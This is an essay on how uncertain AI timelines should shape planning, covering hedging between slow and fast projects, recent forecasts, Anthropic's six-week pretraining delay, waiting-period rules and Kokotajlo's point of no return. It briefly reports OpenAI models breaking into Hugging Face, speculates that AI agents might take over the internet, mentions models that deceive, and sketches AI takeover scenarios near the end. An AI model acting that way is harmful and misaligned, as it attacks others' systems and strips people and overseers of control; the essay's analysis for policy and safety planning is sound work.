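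He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because an early arrival would find people least prepared. The example shows when this makes sense. If ten people face the choice at *p* = 80% and each adds as much as the last, all ten should take the slow project. But the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. Suppose that ten people share the two projects, and that the value of each project grows with the square root of the number working on it. The best split is then:

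| Chance of more than five years | One person alone | Ten people together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Slow | 8 slow, 2 fast |
| 80% | Slow | 8 slow, 2 fast |
| 60% | Slow | 7 slow, 3 fast |
| 40% | Either | 5 slow, 5 fast |
| 20% | Fast | 2 slow, 8 fast |

One person's choice switches all at once at 40%, while the group's shifts gradually. A study can therefore be useless to a student but useful to a foundation that funds hundreds of people. Ord likewise told Wiblin that he wants people to specialise in different horizons. He sees nothing wrong with choosing one, as long as people don't treat it as certain and all make the same bet.

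Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early AI. He suspects that people who already work on making the transition go well may be betting on an early date instead of hedging. He worries that they neglect slow work, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time to write another book. He now considers that a mistake, since a one-in-five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of a book's expected value.

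Slow projects can also grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord chose this example knowing that it had succeeded, and most new organisations do much less well. He also accepts that AI safety work is worth more now, while few people do it, which counts against slow projects. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

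A late date would also change which plans work. By 2035 the United States will have held another presidential election after 2028, and different companies may lead in AI. Export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Ord therefore advises people with long horizons to rely less on the details of today's politics and technology, and to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge. He also advises them to avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

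### Whether the November forecasts change the advice

Ord wrote *Broad Timelines* before METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues then gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Someone who accepts the upper figure assigns at most a 35% chance to having more than five years. In the example, the slow project is then worth at most 3.5, so the fast one is the better choice. At the lower figure, the choice depends on the probability assigned to the years from 2028 to 2031. If those years add another 25% in total, *p* is exactly 40%. The November forecasts can therefore change a decision, and they leave many people who believe them near the point where further information is worth most.

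Ord's own argument also requires him to consider these forecasts. Suppose a reader gives a quarter of the weight to forecasters who put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 50%, and the rest to people who put it at 5%. The combined chance is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%. That is far too high to ignore, but low enough that many slow projects are still worth pursuing.

Tadepalli (2026) thinks, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that people are reacting too quickly. METR's assessment is evidence about how soon AI can automate AI research, but it provides little evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data that can only be collected slowly outside AI companies. METR's report gives people who expected progress to stall there no reason to change their minds. Someone whose plans depend on AI research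 should therefore respond more strongly to the November evidence than someone whose plans depend on law, medicine or politics.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November forecasts but thinks some people have gone too far. He thinks a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen by the end of 2027. Progress is hard to time because a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a great deal. He writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

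Few single projects could pass both halves of this test. Countries are unlikely to negotiate and verify a treaty within a year, and a company that abandons its other work to prepare for 2027 may have little left for 2032. The test works better for a whole government, company or movement, which can do both kinds of work at once. Applied this way, the test is close to Ord's advice but puts more weight on the next year.

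How to divide effort between an early and a late date depends on what work can achieve in each case as well as on the probabilities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy given a certain timeline. If an early date has a 25% chance and a later one 75%, work aimed at the early date needs three times the leverage to deserve equal priority. Ord accepts that this work has advantages, because it is more concrete and fewer people do it. But slow projects have more time to grow if the date is late. Nobody has measured either effect well, so people who agree on every probability can still reasonably divide their effort differently.

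### Measures that make sense at any date

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

The debate over how fast AI can progress is far from settled, so safety decisions that wait for its outcome could be delayed for a long time. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each further gain takes more resources, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where people can check the results and AI can combine great persistence with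 ideas from many fields to find improvements that humans missed.

Many decisions don't have to depend on an estimated date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can use an AI system to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. That is true whether or not the system can improve itself. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without an intelligence explosion, and in September Amodei worried that a more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Better safeguards would be useful even if AI research slowed down right after they were introduced.

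An explosion would still affect how much room people have for error. If AI improves gradually, a company can discover that a safeguard has failed, fix it and try again, but it may be unable to recover from the first failure if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months. Smith's question is therefore a good one to ask about any particular safeguard, but someone deciding how thoroughly to test that safeguard before release also has to consider the debate about explosions.

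Governments can also spend money on keeping their options open. The research organisation RAND proposes this strategy for the United States because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The strategy includes finding out who has how much computing power, developing ways to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans. These measures are useful across a wide range of dates, but less useful if the date is very near, because they take time to put in place.

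Elmore makes the broadest version of this argument. She writes that people have known since at least 2023 that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and that anyone whose plan changes with each new forecast probably has a fragile plan. She considers a campaign for a pause robust because it doesn't depend on exactly how advanced AI is. She makes some exceptions, including for people planning careers.

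### Decisions that depend on the date

Trevor Levin, replying to Elmore, agreed that people plan too much around a single median year but listed several choices that a better forecast would improve. Philanthropists need to know whether to spend now or later. Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the crucial decisions, and whether the people making them will remember what anyone is saying today. Researchers need to know how closely the most important AI systems will resemble the ones they can study now.

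The value of a pause in AI development depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger now, because today's models show many of the relevant problems. This is a good argument about research on the models themselves, but a weaker one against a pause in general, since in 2023 governments could have used the extra time to write laws and companies could have improved their security.

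The researcher Carl Shulman has a related worry that pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. When a commenter raised this with Elmore, she answered that trying to time a campaign so precisely is too clever. She says people are more likely to see a pause as the answer to a crisis if they already know the idea, and she expects a movement to gain influence by using the influence it has. Shulman and Elmore could both be right, because the best time to start campaigning for a pause may be years before the best time to begin one.

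Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause that ends automatically. A moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it, so no one has to forecast how long the safety work will take, as they would to set the length of a pause. But Ord told Wiblin that a moratorium could backfire, for example if developers kept accumulating computing power and crowded just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted.

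**Security.** Lifland and colleagues think that if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method used to train it, and perhaps also the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Whether a company can protect such a model without delaying it depends heavily on the date. Suppose better security takes 18 months to build. If the dangerous model is five years away, the security can be ready in time. If it is a year away, the company has to delay the model by six months or accept the risk of theft.

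**Research and careers.** Several years of work on today's language models could be wasted if the first transformative AI has a different design, which is more likely if it comes late. A student's main question is whether several years of training will be finished in time to be useful. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests, in a comment on Elmore's essay, that people can sometimes become about ten times as influential by first developing skills or building organisations. If so, doing this first is worthwhile as long as the chance of being in time exceeds 10%. Few people can count on a tenfold gain, and for a twofold gain the chance would have to exceed 50%. Elmore adds that doctoral students can do useful work while they study, as she did when she organised students at Harvard.

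**Legislation.** Another commenter, David Manheim, points out that if a society needs a policy against 90% unemployment or human extinction, it needs the same policy whether it has five years or seven. He accepts that the politics may differ. A lobbyist who expects transformative AI before January 2029 has to persuade the present US administration, while one who expects it in 2035 can't know which party will be in power.

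Legislators can reduce their dependence on forecasts by writing rules that are triggered by events. Amodei proposes that a company should have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Legislators would have to pass the law before such a model arrives, but they would not need to know when that will be. A rule that takes effect only after a warning sign needs more care, because a sign that appears six months before the danger is too late if Congress takes a year to respond.

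### Forecasts that change events

Unlike astronomers who forecast eclipses, people who forecast AI can affect what they forecast, because their audience includes the people who build and regulate it.

Amodei, for example, wrote in September that he was calling for slower progress because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

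Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will have found better methods, and the delayed run can use them. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop itself. Each new model has to wait before it can help to build the next one, so the delay recurs with every generation. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland gives these median estimates:

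| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates also come from a group whose August model did not predict the acceleration the group believed it saw in November, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than the exact numbers.

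The figure of 2 to 3 days also measures only one possible benefit of a delay. If Anthropic finishes its security work in those six weeks, it will train the next model behind better defences, even if that model becomes dangerous almost as soon as it would have without the pause. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice if the pause were only for show.

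Forecasts can also bring an event closer. An investor convinced that AI will soon do most jobs has a reason to invest in AI companies, and a company that expects a rival to build such AI next year has a reason to hurry. In a comment on Elmore's essay, the blogger titotal asked why people who worry about AI try to convince the public that timelines are short. Levin thinks specific forecasts can help people stop treating the outcome as inevitable. Amodei's change of mind supports Levin, but investors' reactions are harder to observe, so nobody knows whether published forecasts have slowed AI down or sped it up overall.

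Because people may react, a forecast that assumes no slowdown differs from a prediction of what will happen. Lifland and colleagues gave the first kind in November. To convert it into the second, a forecaster has to add the chance of a slowdown:

P(by 2028) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2028 if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2028 if slowdown)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown in AI development, and a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecaster could then accurately say that the milestone will probably arrive before 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and also that, overall, it probably won't arrive by then.

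A student who can't influence AI policy should plan around the 45%. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down should compare the 60% with the 10%, because those are the estimates without and with a slowdown. The 45% includes the chance of a slowdown, which might happen only if legislators vote for it, so a legislator who used that figure could decide the risk was moderate and vote against the slowdown.

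People will also be tempted to judge such forecasts unfairly. Ord expects many to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly, because newspapers presented an illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. If the year is quiet because governments or companies slowed AI down, the forecasters' warnings may have contributed to that decision.

### The last date on which action helps

Nearly all these forecasts are about what AI can do. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that planners need a different date, the point of no return, in his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He gives three examples of how that point could come before any AI was in charge.

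- A company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety methods. They make so much money that slowing them down, or keeping them out of positions of power, has become politically impossible.
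- AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI developers can no longer take the risks seriously.

The second and third examples need no superintelligence, so even a perfect forecast of superintelligence would miss them. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years and that the process may already have begun.

Ord chose his definition of transformative AI partly to solve the same problem. He described it to Wiblin as "the deadline for alignment", because it refers to AI that could take over if it wanted to. That definition suits alignment research, but other measures can have earlier deadlines. If Kokotajlo's second example came true in 2032, someone preparing restrictions on AI for Ord's median of 2038 would be six years late.

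To use such a deadline, a planner has to subtract the time a measure takes. If a treaty would become impossible in 2031 and takes three years to negotiate and one to put into effect, countries have to start negotiating by 2027. The start date then depends as much on how long diplomacy takes as on how fast AI advances.

People disagree about the first of these at least as much as about the second. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of safety work could make a great difference, and considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Both men could accept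 the same date for a superhuman AI researcher and still recommend different policies.

Forecasters can't build a track record of predicting the point of no return, but planners can often see the deadline for a particular measure more clearly. A company that improves a model's security after a theft can't get the stolen copy back, so the deadline for securing models is the day a model worth stealing first exists. That day may come well before AI can do all of a company's research.
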